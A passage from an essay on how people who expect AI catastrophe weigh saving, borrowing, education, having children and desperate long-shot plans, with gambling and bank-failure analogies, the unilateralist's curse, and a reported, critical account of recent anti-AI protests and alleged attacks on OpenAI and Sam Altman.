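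Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, then compared nineteen OECD members, mostly rich democracies, in the early 1980s. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely went with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. This seems too large to be the effect of those people's fear alone. If a tenth of the population had been saving 10% of their income like everybody else, and fear made them stop, the national rate would fall by only one point. To lower it by 4.1 points, they would have to spend 31% more than they earned. Perhaps the people who didn't expect a war were also more worried in those countries, or perhaps the countries differed in some way that Slemrod had not measured. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest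 personal saving rates in the industrialised world. With only nineteen countries, one such case can greatly affect the result.

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone interviews from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and planned to save less, even after the researchers allowed for demographic, economic and psychological differences. An unmeasured factor could still explain both the fear and the lower saving. But several kinds of data show the same pattern, which is the one the two-period model predicts. We can't tell from these studies whether people cut their saving by the right amount.

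### Mowshowitz's advice

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered questions from people who wanted to know what to do about the risk of AI catastrophe. He thought that advanced AI would very likely destroy everything of value if anyone built it reasonably soon, but that it might not arrive for a long time. His central claim was that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone who expects catastrophe fairly soon.

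Mowshowitz told readers to do "most (but not all)" of the retirement saving they normally would. Under the two-period model, this is about right for someone who sees a 20% risk before retirement and rather high for someone who sees 50%. But the model leaves out some of his reasons. Savings have uses besides retirement, and a person with money might be able to do something important with it as a crisis approached. An American could also empty a retirement account early, in about a week, by paying a 10% penalty and the tax due. Someone whose employer matched her contributions would still come out well ahead, though many workplace plans limit what current employees can withdraw.

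He also worried about how the decision would affect the person making it. He thought living as if there were no tomorrow might be fun for a month but would then begin to feel hollow, and she would start to dread the ordinary future she hadn't prepared for. It is also harder to admit a mistake when the consequences would be dire, so a woman who has spent her pension because she believes the world is ending has a strong motive not to notice evidence that she is wrong.

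He said that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, did not pay into their retirement accounts. He gave no source for this. He was unsure whether they had been foolish, given how close the world came to nuclear war.

One commenter on the post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* went further than Mowshowitz would. They regretted every pension payment they had made, having become more confident about the future after Google announced Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024. By contrast, the blogger jefftk writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he expects serious changes within two to five years and plans for them in his job, which is detecting new pathogens, but mostly ignores them at home. He saves for retirement, agrees to play at dances a year or more ahead, and used past electricity prices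 to decide whether to buy more solar panels. He admits that from one point of view this makes no sense.

In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the two people who replied had stopped. One argued that the prospect of a permanent underclass is a reason to keep saving. The other had become more careful with money, and thought that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare for surviving, since she would have decades left to live if she did. In the equal-period model, an 80% risk would cut such a person's saving to a third of the normal amount.

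### Borrowing against the end of the world

A person who cuts her savings can rebuild them if she changes her mind, but she would still have to repay a loan. People sometimes tell those who expect AI catastrophe that if they really believed it, they would borrow as much as they could and never pay it back. Mowshowitz thought satisfying such critics was a very bad reason to do something irreversible. He advised against taking on a lot of debt, apart from a mortgage, and asked readers what they would do if the loan came due in 2033 and the world was still there.

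An estimate of the yearly risk lets us check when the critics would be right. Suppose a man borrows $10,000 at 7% a year and must repay it all, with interest, after ten years. If he is alive then, he will owe about $19,700. If he puts the risk of catastrophe over those ten years at 50%, his expected repayment is about $9,800, so he roughly breaks even. If he puts it at 20%, his expected repayment is about $15,700, which is $5,700 more than he borrowed. At 20% interest, which a credit card might charge, he would need a ten-year risk of about 84% to break even.

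Even these figures make borrowing look better than it is, because they count a dollar as equally valuable in every future. The borrower would have to come up with the $19,700 after he had spent the loan and might have lost his job. So a person can consistently think that AI will probably kill everyone this decade and still refuse to borrow. Mowshowitz added that people need far less certainty to warn others or spend their time working on the problem than to stake their finances on catastrophe.

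### Leaving university

Slemrod suspected that fear of war might discourage people from investing in education as well as from saving, but he did not test this. Students, like people saving for a pension, pay first and benefit later, but half a degree is usually worth much less than half the value of a full one.

For a student who expects AI catastrophe, the financial case for staying in education depends heavily on how many years of study she has left. Suppose each year costs her $40,000 in fees and lost pay, and the degree would raise her earnings by $10,000 a year for 30 years, a total of $300,000. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that catastrophe will come before she can benefit, her expected gain is $150,000. A student in her final year has only $40,000 left to pay and should finish. A student with the same forecast who is about to begin a four-year course would have to pay $160,000,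 slightly more than she can expect to get back, so she has a financial reason to do something else.

Automation can change whether a degree is worth finishing, even if everyone survives. If there is also an even chance that AI will take over the jobs the degree prepares her for, the expected gain drops to $75,000. The final-year student should still finish, but somebody with two years left should hesitate. Mowshowitz thought nobody could predict which jobs would disappear, and in 2023 he advised readers to stay flexible and, if in doubt, learn to code. Coding looks less safe now that AI models write so much software.

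These calculations leave out everything a student values about university besides her future salary, as well as what she might do with the time if she left. Someone who leaves to work on AI safety is not giving up on the future, and she may have good reason to hurry if she thinks only the next few years matter. If her university will hold her place for a year, she can try the work and go back if it doesn't work out. The student who wrote about turning 20 had found a less drastic compromise, which was to skip lectures.

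### Having children

In online discussions, some people who expect AI to transform the world soon have written that they feel torn about having children or now think they are less likely to. Mowshowitz told such readers to have children. He argued that children make the world better "even if the world then ends", and said he would much rather exist briefly than never exist. He could think of only a handful of people whose work on AI was so important that he might advise them differently.

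If he is right that a short life is better than none, then even a high chance of extinction isn't a decisive reason against having a child, because the child's expected life would be shorter but still good. People can reasonably reject this. They might think it wrong to create a person who will probably be killed at five, however happy those years are, and they might not be able to bear watching it happen.

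Readers of *AI practical advice for the worried*, the copy of his advice on LessWrong, raised a different objection. One pointed out that a child might live for billions of years in a utopia but might also suffer an "extremely horrendous" fate, worse than dying. Another was puzzled that so many people agreed, because most readers of the forum seemed to think such extreme suffering very unlikely for anyone alive today. How much a small chance of it matters depends on how bad it would be. If, to use invented figures, a child had a 50% chance of five good years, a 49.9% chance of 80 good years, and a 0.1% chance of the terrible fate, the first two possibilities would be worth about 42 good years in expectation. To outweigh them, the terrible fate would have to be as bad as about 42,000 good years are good. Some people think endless torture would be at least that bad, so for them the decision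 depends much more on this small probability than on the chance of extinction.

Waiting to see what happens with AI before deciding whether to have children is also a choice, and it carries more risk with age. A 25-year-old can wait five years without losing much, but a 38-year-old woman who waits that long may find that the catastrophe never came and she can no longer have children.

People who already have children have to decide what to prepare them for. jefftk raises his for essentially the world of the recent past. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his children, but he saw no use in telling them that they might not grow up. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, another parent writes that their children seem more viscerally worried about climate change and pandas losing their habitat than about AI, because they have heard more about those problems from other people. The essay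 quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, it should find them doing "sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis. The parent finds this useful but thinks it understates the need to try hard to prevent the disaster. Soares also referred to Lewis's essay when he talked about preventing catastrophe on the podcast, and said the bomb should find people "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties".

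## Why a small chance of survival makes long-shot gambles attractive

While people who empty their savings because they expect AI catastrophe mostly risk their own money, others may be tempted to gamble with everyone's future. They reason that if humanity will almost certainly die, careful work can't save it, but a reckless plan might. Such a plan is a high-variance action, meaning its possible results range from large benefit to large harm. This reasoning is correct in some games.

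### When a player should bet everything

Suppose a woman owes 80 units of money to a loan shark who will kill her if she can't pay. She has 10. A casino lets her bet any amount she has, and each time she has a 45% chance of winning that amount and a 55% chance of losing it. On average, she loses a tenth of what she bets.

If she bets one unit at a time until she has 80 or nothing, her chance of reaching 80 is

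((0.55/0.45)¹⁰ − 1) / ((0.55/0.45)⁸⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.0000007,

which is less than one in a million. If she stakes everything each time, she needs to win three bets in a row, going from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. Her chance of that is 0.45³, or about 9%. Fixed bets of other sizes fall in between:

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 80 units |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.00007% |
| 2 units | 0.06% |
| 5 units | 2.1% |
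| 10 units | 5.6% |
| Everything she has | 9.1% |

Mathematicians use the name "bold play" for staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are against the player, no other strategy gives her a better chance of reaching the target. Kyle Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* gives formulas that explain why. The woman loses a little on average with each bet. If she bets one unit at a time, she will place about 100 bets on average before she is ruined, whereas bold play takes fewer than two.

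The advice reverses if the odds favour her. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, she would reach 80 units about 87% of the time by betting one unit at a time, but only 17% of the time by staking everything on each bet. Bold play also makes sense only because having 79 units would be as bad for her as having none. At the original, unfavourable odds, it leaves her with 7.3 units on average, so someone who just wanted more money would do better to keep the 10 units.

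Small changes to the rules can also stop bold play from being the best strategy. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports that researchers found this can happen if her debt grows with every bet, though one might expect that to make her play even more boldly. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* proves that the same can happen if the casino sets a maximum stake.

### Failing banks

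Economists call a similar idea gambling for resurrection. Imagine a bank that owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 90. If it closed today, its owners would get nothing. They could instead make an investment with a 30% chance of raising the assets to 120 and a 70% chance of cutting them to 50. This would reduce the average value of the assets from 90 to 71. But the owners would keep 20 if the investment succeeded and lose nothing more if it failed, so on average they would gain 6, while whoever has to repay the depositors would lose 25.

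American savings and loan associations, which mainly lent money for mortgages, had this incentive to gamble in the 1980s. The government insured their deposits and charged risky associations no more for the insurance than safe ones. Regulators let many associations stay open after they became insolvent. In *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991) followed the 300 largest associations that were short of capital at the end of 1979. Ten years later, 13% had recovered and 55% had failed or merged, while the rest were still operating with too little capital.

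The researchers considered whether the survivors had gambled like the others and been luckier. The two groups behaved alike in the early 1980s, but in the middle of the decade the associations that eventually recovered reduced their risks, while the others pursued risky, rapid growth. This doesn't prove that caution saved the survivors, because the associations in the worst trouble had the most reason to gamble and might have failed anyway.

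Many failing banks don't gamble. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 generally cut their risks by slowing their lending, selling new shares and paying smaller dividends. The later version, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), notes that regulation, managers' own interests and the value of staying in business can all outweigh the temptation to gamble.

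Individuals may feel a similar temptation. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested the idea that people try to keep enough resources to cover their basic needs. If so, people just above that level should avoid risks, because they have much to lose, and people below it should take them. In data from Britain and France, poverty was linked to both kinds of behavior, as the idea predicts.

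Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival may feel there is nothing left to lose, even though a 1% chance for 8 billion people is 80 million lives in expectation. A plan that cut the chance to zero would lose those lives. Someone who gambled on a long shot would also be risking mostly other people's lives, much as the bank's owners risk somebody else's money.

### "Otherwise we are dead anyway"

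The woman in the casino knows her odds, her target and the rules, but nobody knows these things about AI. People who want to justify a desperate plan often assume what they don't know. In Yudkowsky's 2022 post on dying with dignity, an imagined reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader admits there are strong arguments against it, but wants to act as though it will work, because if those arguments are correct "we're all dead anyways".

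If everyone will die whatever we do when a certain assumption is false, we should plan for the case where it is true, because our choices matter only in that case. This reasoning doesn't apply if some plan could save us even when the assumption is false. Suppose careful work gives humanity a 3% chance of survival whether or not the assumption holds, while a clever scheme gives a 20% chance if it is true and none if it is false. A person who takes the assumption for granted compares 20% with 3% and chooses the scheme. But if the assumption has only a 10% chance of being true, the scheme's overall chance is 2%, and she has chosen the worse plan.

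Yudkowsky's practical objection was that people don't stop at one assumption. They keep running into unpleasant facts, and each time they say that they may as well suppose the fact isn't true, since otherwise they are doomed. Someone might first assume that alignment will turn out to be easy, then that one careful company will stay ahead of its rivals, and then that its managers will listen to her. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being true once she has granted the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true is

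0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Even if her plan were certain to succeed in that case, it would give humanity a 0.1% chance of survival. If careful work offered 1%, she would have given up nine-tenths of humanity's chance while feeling that she was finally making progress. Yudkowsky thought that if expected utility ever justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one such bet in her life, and he doubted that people who reason this way count how many they have made.

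He also thought that some miracle was much more likely to happen than any particular one people hoped for. Someone who has committed everything to one hope has little left for any other.

It can still be reasonable to work on something improbable. Ladish distinguished between assuming "comfortable improbabilities" and working on something that has to succeed if humanity is to survive. He expected any workable plan to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to choose one of them and start, even if the others probably won't happen in time. For example, a researcher might develop a way to check whether companies are obeying a treaty before any government has agreed to sign one. Her work will probably never be used, because the chances of each thing going right still have to be multiplied together. But unlike the person with the clever scheme, she hasn't pretended that the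 treaty exists, and governments can still try something else if it never does.

### Plans that look better than they are

Yudkowsky thought that aligning a superintelligence would resemble building rockets or securing computers, where untested designs usually fail for reasons their makers did not foresee. He guessed that a plan that looked certain to work, even to him, might really have a 50% chance, and that one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. He gave no data for these figures, and the second can't be true of every plan. But there is a good statistical reason to expect a plan chosen as the best available to do worse than estimated.

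Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that even if people's estimates are right on average, the option that looks best will usually turn out worse than its estimate. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from their paper in which somebody compares three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and with ten such options it would be about 1.54. A desperate person who looks through many wild schemes is therefore likely to find one that seems promising, even if none of them is any good.

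She can correct for this if she has some idea of how such schemes usually turn out. Say that they change the chance of survival by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that her estimates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a scheme seems to her to add 2 points, she should expect it to add

2 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.4 points.

If wild schemes lower the chance of survival by 1 point on average, which seems quite possible, she should expect this one to lower it by 0.4 points, even if it looks promising. A commenter on Ladish's post thought it was much easier to come up with a plan that would do huge damage than one that would solve the problem.

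Cautious plans can disappoint too, as MIRI's research programme did, but MIRI could try something else afterwards. A desperate gamble that fails may make it harder for anyone to try again.

Yudkowsky objected partly because hopeless schemes take people, money and attention away from better ones. He also thought such schemes were usually harmful, because their inventors answer objections by saying that everyone is doomed if the scheme fails. Inventors who can dismiss any objection this way have no reason to look for side effects.

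A failed gamble can also damage trust. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* describes an experiment with small groups of volunteers. Those whose resources fell below a set threshold became more likely to steal from others in their group, which reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. The volunteers had only a small cash bonus at stake, so the result may not carry over to people who are afraid of dying. Any loss of trust would still matter, because the best hopes of preventing AI catastrophe depend on cooperation between governments and companies that already distrust one another.

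Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that a 20-year-old allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. After the attempted firebombing, *You can’t trust violence* warned that such attacks would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse for crackdowns and make international cooperation harder. Each of these effects would close off other routes to survival.

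Desperation doesn't make a plan more likely to work. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky asks how certain you would have to be that your child has terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. He answers that your certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Expecting catastrophe can make a person willing to sacrifice more for a remedy, but she still needs a reason to think the remedy works.

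### Outs that nobody has thought of

A losing *Magic* player can sensibly bet everything on drawing one card because she knows what is in her deck. Several people who replied to Ladish worried that his advice to "play to your outs" would encourage similar gambles with AI, where nobody has comparable knowledge.

One of them wanted the advice to warn that something that looks like an out may not be one, and that the outs you know about may be only a small share of those that exist. The commenter suggested that readers imagine, until they feel it in their bones, somebody screaming at them that they will never know all their outs. People simply don't ask whether anyone on Earth has a better idea or ever will, and then a terrible plan looks reasonable because it seems to be the only one left.

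Here is an example with invented numbers. A woman knows of one route to survival and gives it a 0.5% chance. Other routes that she hasn't thought of have a combined chance of 1.5%, so humanity's overall chance is about 2%. She finds a drastic plan that would double the chance of her own route but halve the chance of all the others, perhaps by turning governments against everyone who works on the problem. The overall chance would then be

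1% + 0.75% = 1.75%.

She believes that she has doubled humanity's chance of survival, but she has reduced it by an eighth.

One of the unknown routes is that the danger may be smaller than she thinks. Another commenter pointed out that if you could still win because the next few turns go better than you expect, sensible ordinary play is nearly always better than staking the game on one card. Similarly, people who despair over AI might survive because alignment turns out to be easier than they thought, provided nobody does something disastrous in the meantime.

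A third commenter doubted whether the advice would work for a large group. If a hundred people without shared leadership each play to their own outs, they may spend much of their effort undoing one another's work.

Ladish accepted that the risk was real, but he thought a shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than an excess of dangerous ones. Another commenter said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That is only partly reassuring, since the cult fell far short of its aims but still killed people. The commenter who had asked for warnings expected Ladish's post to help most readers, but pointed out that even a few who reacted badly could do a lot of harm.

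### When anyone can act alone

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits from England to Australia and released them, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits there, but one person was enough to cause the damage. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of what can go wrong when each member of a group can act without the others.

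In their model, several people who all want to do good are each deciding whether to carry out the same plan. The plan is in fact harmful, with a value of −1. Each person's estimate of its value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good plan. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake and goes ahead is

1 − 0.84^N.

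In the model, the chance that someone acts when they shouldn't is 16% with one person, about 50% with four, and about 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, but the group still acts too often because the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate. The harm is worse if nobody can undo the action.

The formula treats people's errors as independent. People who worry about AI catastrophe read many of the same writers, so their errors probably overlap, and a hundred of them may be less dangerous than a hundred strangers. But they are less likely to catch the mistakes they share by discussing the plan with one another.

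Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also set a higher bar for acting when others could carry out the same plan. For example, four people might each be able to act on a plan that is as likely to be good as bad. If their estimates err by as much as such plans vary in value, each should act only if the plan looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing. Simpler remedies, which the researchers sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", are to obey existing laws or accept a majority vote. If nobody can hold a vote, people can imagine how it would go and follow that result.

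The obvious objection is that humanity owes a great deal to people who refused to comply. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest imagining a vote that includes outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

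History is also an unreliable guide here because it includes only gambles that humanity survived. If one had ended humanity, nobody would be alive to look back on it. Even if lone dissenters have done more good than harm so far, that is weak evidence about a plan that could eliminate every chance of survival at once.

AI developers face the same problem. If several companies could release a dangerously powerful system, and each honestly estimates whether the system is safe, the company that most underestimates the danger will probably release first.

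### Being wrong about the odds

The case for a desperate plan also depends on an estimate of humanity's chance of survival without it. Suppose a plan is equally likely to add two percentage points to that chance or cut it to zero. If the chance is 1% without the plan, the plan leads to either 3% or zero, which raises the average to 1.5%. If it is 20%, the plan leads to either 22% or zero, which lowers the average to 11%.

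A woman might be 80% sure that the true figure is 1%, but think there is a 20% chance that it is 20%, as more hopeful people believe.

| | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| If survival stands at 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| If survival stands at 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Her average over both cases | 4.8% | 3.4% |

She should refuse, even though she thinks the plan would probably help. If her gloomier figure is right, the plan adds only half a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, but if it is wrong, the plan subtracts nine. She would have to be about 95% sure of the gloomier figure for the plan to break even.

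The plan is worth trying only if her average estimate of the chance of survival is below 2%, and few people's estimates are that low once they allow for being wrong. Even the five MIRI researchers in the earlier survey gave humanity a 20% chance of avoiding disaster on average. Someone who gave all five views equal weight would expect the plan to cut the chance of survival from 20% to 11%.

She may also misjudge the plan's chance of working. Even if the chance of survival really is 1%, a plan that raises it to 3% if it works and cuts it to zero if it fails must work more than a third of the time to be worth trying. If she thinks the plan has a 50% chance of working but the real figure is 10%, trying it lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0.3%.

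Other people may be considering similar plans. Suppose survival stands at 1%, several people each try a plan of this kind, and a single failure is enough to doom everyone. With two people, the average is

0.5² × 5% = 1.25%,

since both must succeed, and together they would raise survival to 5%. With three people, the average falls to about 0.9%, which is worse than if nobody had acted. With ten, it is 0.02%. Each of them could have calculated correctly that her own plan would raise humanity's chances, as long as she forgot about the others.

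### Bold bets that are still worth making

These problems are much smaller when a failed plan leaves everyone no worse off. Suppose an unusual line of alignment research has a 5% chance of adding two percentage points to the probability of survival and otherwise has no effect. On average it adds 0.1 points, or 8 million lives, whether the probability of survival is 1% or 20%. A researcher can therefore be badly wrong about humanity's prospects and still be right to try it, provided she has no better use for her time.

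It also helps if many people try. If ten researchers pursue ten independent ideas of this kind, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will succeed. Most of them will spend years on something that doesn't work, but their failures won't stop the others from succeeding.

A short deadline can justify boldness too. If the woman in the casino had a 55% chance of winning each bet, she would normally do best with small stakes. But if she had time for only three bets before the casino closed, small stakes couldn't get her to 80, while staking everything each time would give her a 17% chance. Someone who expects catastrophe within three years is in a similar position, and may be right to leave a safe job for a long-shot project that could succeed quickly. They risk their own career, and can probably find other work if the project fails.

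Large groups can make bold bets without falling into the unilateralist's curse. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss whether the work was safe. Nobody had confirmed the danger, and if it had turned out to be imaginary, they would have lost some months of promising research. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on rules for starting again.

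A company that rushes to build superintelligence because it expects a careless rival to get there first can be reckless without breaking any law. If it loses control of the system, it won't get a second attempt. The people it puts at risk haven't agreed to the gamble, and its own managers judge the odds.

Yudkowsky's preferred long shot is an international treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he proposes putting the specialised chips that run the largest AI systems in a limited number of data centres, under international supervision. He thinks halfway measures would achieve very little, because closing 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly. If he is right, an ambitious treaty may be a better bet than a modest national law, even if the treaty will probably fail and the law would probably pass.

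Trying to negotiate a treaty restricting AI is a reversible gamble. If the talks collapse, alignment researchers can carry on as before, and if the treaty turns out to be unnecessary, its members can relax it, though people will have waited longer for whatever benefits AI would have brought. Enforcing the treaty might not be reversible. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails, even one in North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with them. But governments could not undo an airstrike that had started a war, so they would have to judge that risk separately from the decision to negotiate.

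## Protest, sabotage and violence in the name of preventing catastrophe

Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to use force against illegal data centres, but he opposes private citizens doing so. Since late 2025, San Francisco police have dealt with two men who feared that AI would end humanity. One allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff, and the other allegedly attacked its chief executive's home. Many more people with the same fear have protested legally, or have broken the law openly without hurting anyone.

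### Protest and civil disobedience

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. It counts property damage as violence and bars its volunteers from trespassing or blocking gates. A separate organisation, PauseAI US, was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress the week someone attacked Altman's home.

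Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, thought its methods too timid. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience. Its members break minor laws in public, expect to be arrested, and say they will not hurt anybody. Police arrested Kirchner in February 2025 for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office. Reichstadter went to the county jail that December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

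In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Reichstadter had by then left Stop AI amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), though the group says it removed him. The strikers openly sought to make the companies stop racing towards superintelligence, but neither company stopped. A hunger strike is lawful and endangers only the person who chooses it. It can still be a desperate act, because the striker may ruin his health for a concession that no company will make while its rivals carry on.

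### The lockdown at OpenAI

Shortly before 11 a.m. on Friday 21 November 2025, police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The company then told its employees there to stay inside. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a report in Wired, quoted an internal message saying that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The next day, Stop AI identified the man as Kirchner.

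Nobody attacked OpenAI that day. A member of the company's security team told staff there was no indication of active threat activity, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and he may have tried to acquire weapons, but these claims remain allegations. He disappeared without giving his side of the story and was still missing in April 2026.

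Most of what we know about his motive comes from colleagues. Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected leader a few weeks earlier, said that Kirchner punched him several times in the head when he refused to hand over the group's money. By Hall's account, Kirchner apologised the next morning but said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Friends said he was under great strain and often talked about AI killing his sister. He had also just lost an argument about the wording of a protest, and Hall thought he felt betrayed by the group's move away from gloomy messages. Fear of extinction was probably part of his motive, but so was a quarrel in a small organisation he had helped to found.

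### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he had come to California to kill Altman, and that he threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the federal complaint, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), officers found him with a document that argued against AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and admitted trying to kill Altman.

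He also faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and pleaded not guilty to them in May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His lawyers called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court heard at a July hearing that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, although the defence was not asking for that. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

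If the document is his, fear of AI clearly shaped what he did. But it ends with a letter telling Altman that, if he survives, he should treat it as "a sign from the divine". That fits the defence's account at least as well as it fits a man acting on a reasoned argument about extinction. Psychosis and sincere fear can also occur together, and the illness can turn a widely shared worry into a personal mission.

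Other attacks that month are weaker evidence about people who expect AI catastrophe. Two days after the first attack, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property. Police arrested two people and released them without charge, and no motive is publicly known. Earlier in April, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that police had named no suspect and given no motive. Some residents had objected to the data centre, and people can oppose one for reasons unrelated to extinction.

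People also sabotage AI projects for reasons other than expecting catastrophe. In *War Against Technology* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, dates the recent run of incidents from November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site. He treats such attacks as part of a much older hostility to technology in general. A count of violence that comes from expecting AI catastrophe should exclude most of these cases until there is evidence of motive, which leaves very few.

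### "If you really believed it"

People who fear AI often hear that if they truly thought it could kill everyone, they would be bombing AI companies. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and *You can’t trust violence* both answer this way of thinking. The second notes that for years the calls for violence over extinction risk have come from people who aren't worried about it. The taunt resembles the one about borrowing money and never paying it back, but it is far more dangerous if somebody takes it seriously. With its hidden premises added, it says:

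1. AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Violence against AI companies would make that much less likely.
3. Nothing peaceful would work as well.
4. People should do whatever most reduces the risk, whoever gets hurt.
5. So anyone who sincerely believes the first premise would turn to violence.

Critics use the argument to show that the believers are insincere, and a desperate person could use it to talk himself into an attack. Both uses depend on the second, third and fourth premises, which the first premise does not support.

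The second premise is false, as far as anyone can tell. Several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI, and each has many people who could replace an absent executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered within days to hire him and any employees who wanted to join him, so even the collapse of OpenAI might only have moved the work to Microsoft. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* guessed that an attacker thinks of Altman as one of the causes of the race and concludes that removing him would gain time, which the commenter called an impoverished model based on association. Violence would also give the companies a reason to work more secretly.

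The third premise leaves out how an attack discredits peaceful efforts. Elmore was travelling to Washington to ask for new laws on the day of the attack, and when she landed she faced questions about the attacker, whom she had never met. Her group had no part in the crime but lost days because of it.

Someone who rejects the fourth premise may be as frightened as anybody else. Most people think it wrong to kill or maim someone who is not attacking them, and they don't drop that belief when their forecasts get worse. An attacker can't plead self-defence, which usually requires that the threat be imminent and that force be necessary to stop it. An engineer asleep at home is not about to kill anyone, and hurting her would not stop the other companies. Philosophers disagree about whether a great enough emergency can override ordinary moral rules, but such an exception would not justify an act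 that fails to avert the emergency.

People who expect AI to cause extinction have discussed violence at length, and nearly all of them have rejected it, although some readers of these debates call them inconsistent for refusing to discuss it. Mowshowitz writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the vast majority of prominent people worried about extinction have for years condemned all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law.

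The behavior of ordinary believers also counts against the argument. If the 2026 survey of registered voters is right, over 40 million of them think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct, but reporters have found only two alleged cases of violence or threats that seem to involve this fear. Most of these voters may not hold the belief strongly, but the activists and researchers who have spent years on the problem do, and almost all of them are peaceful too.

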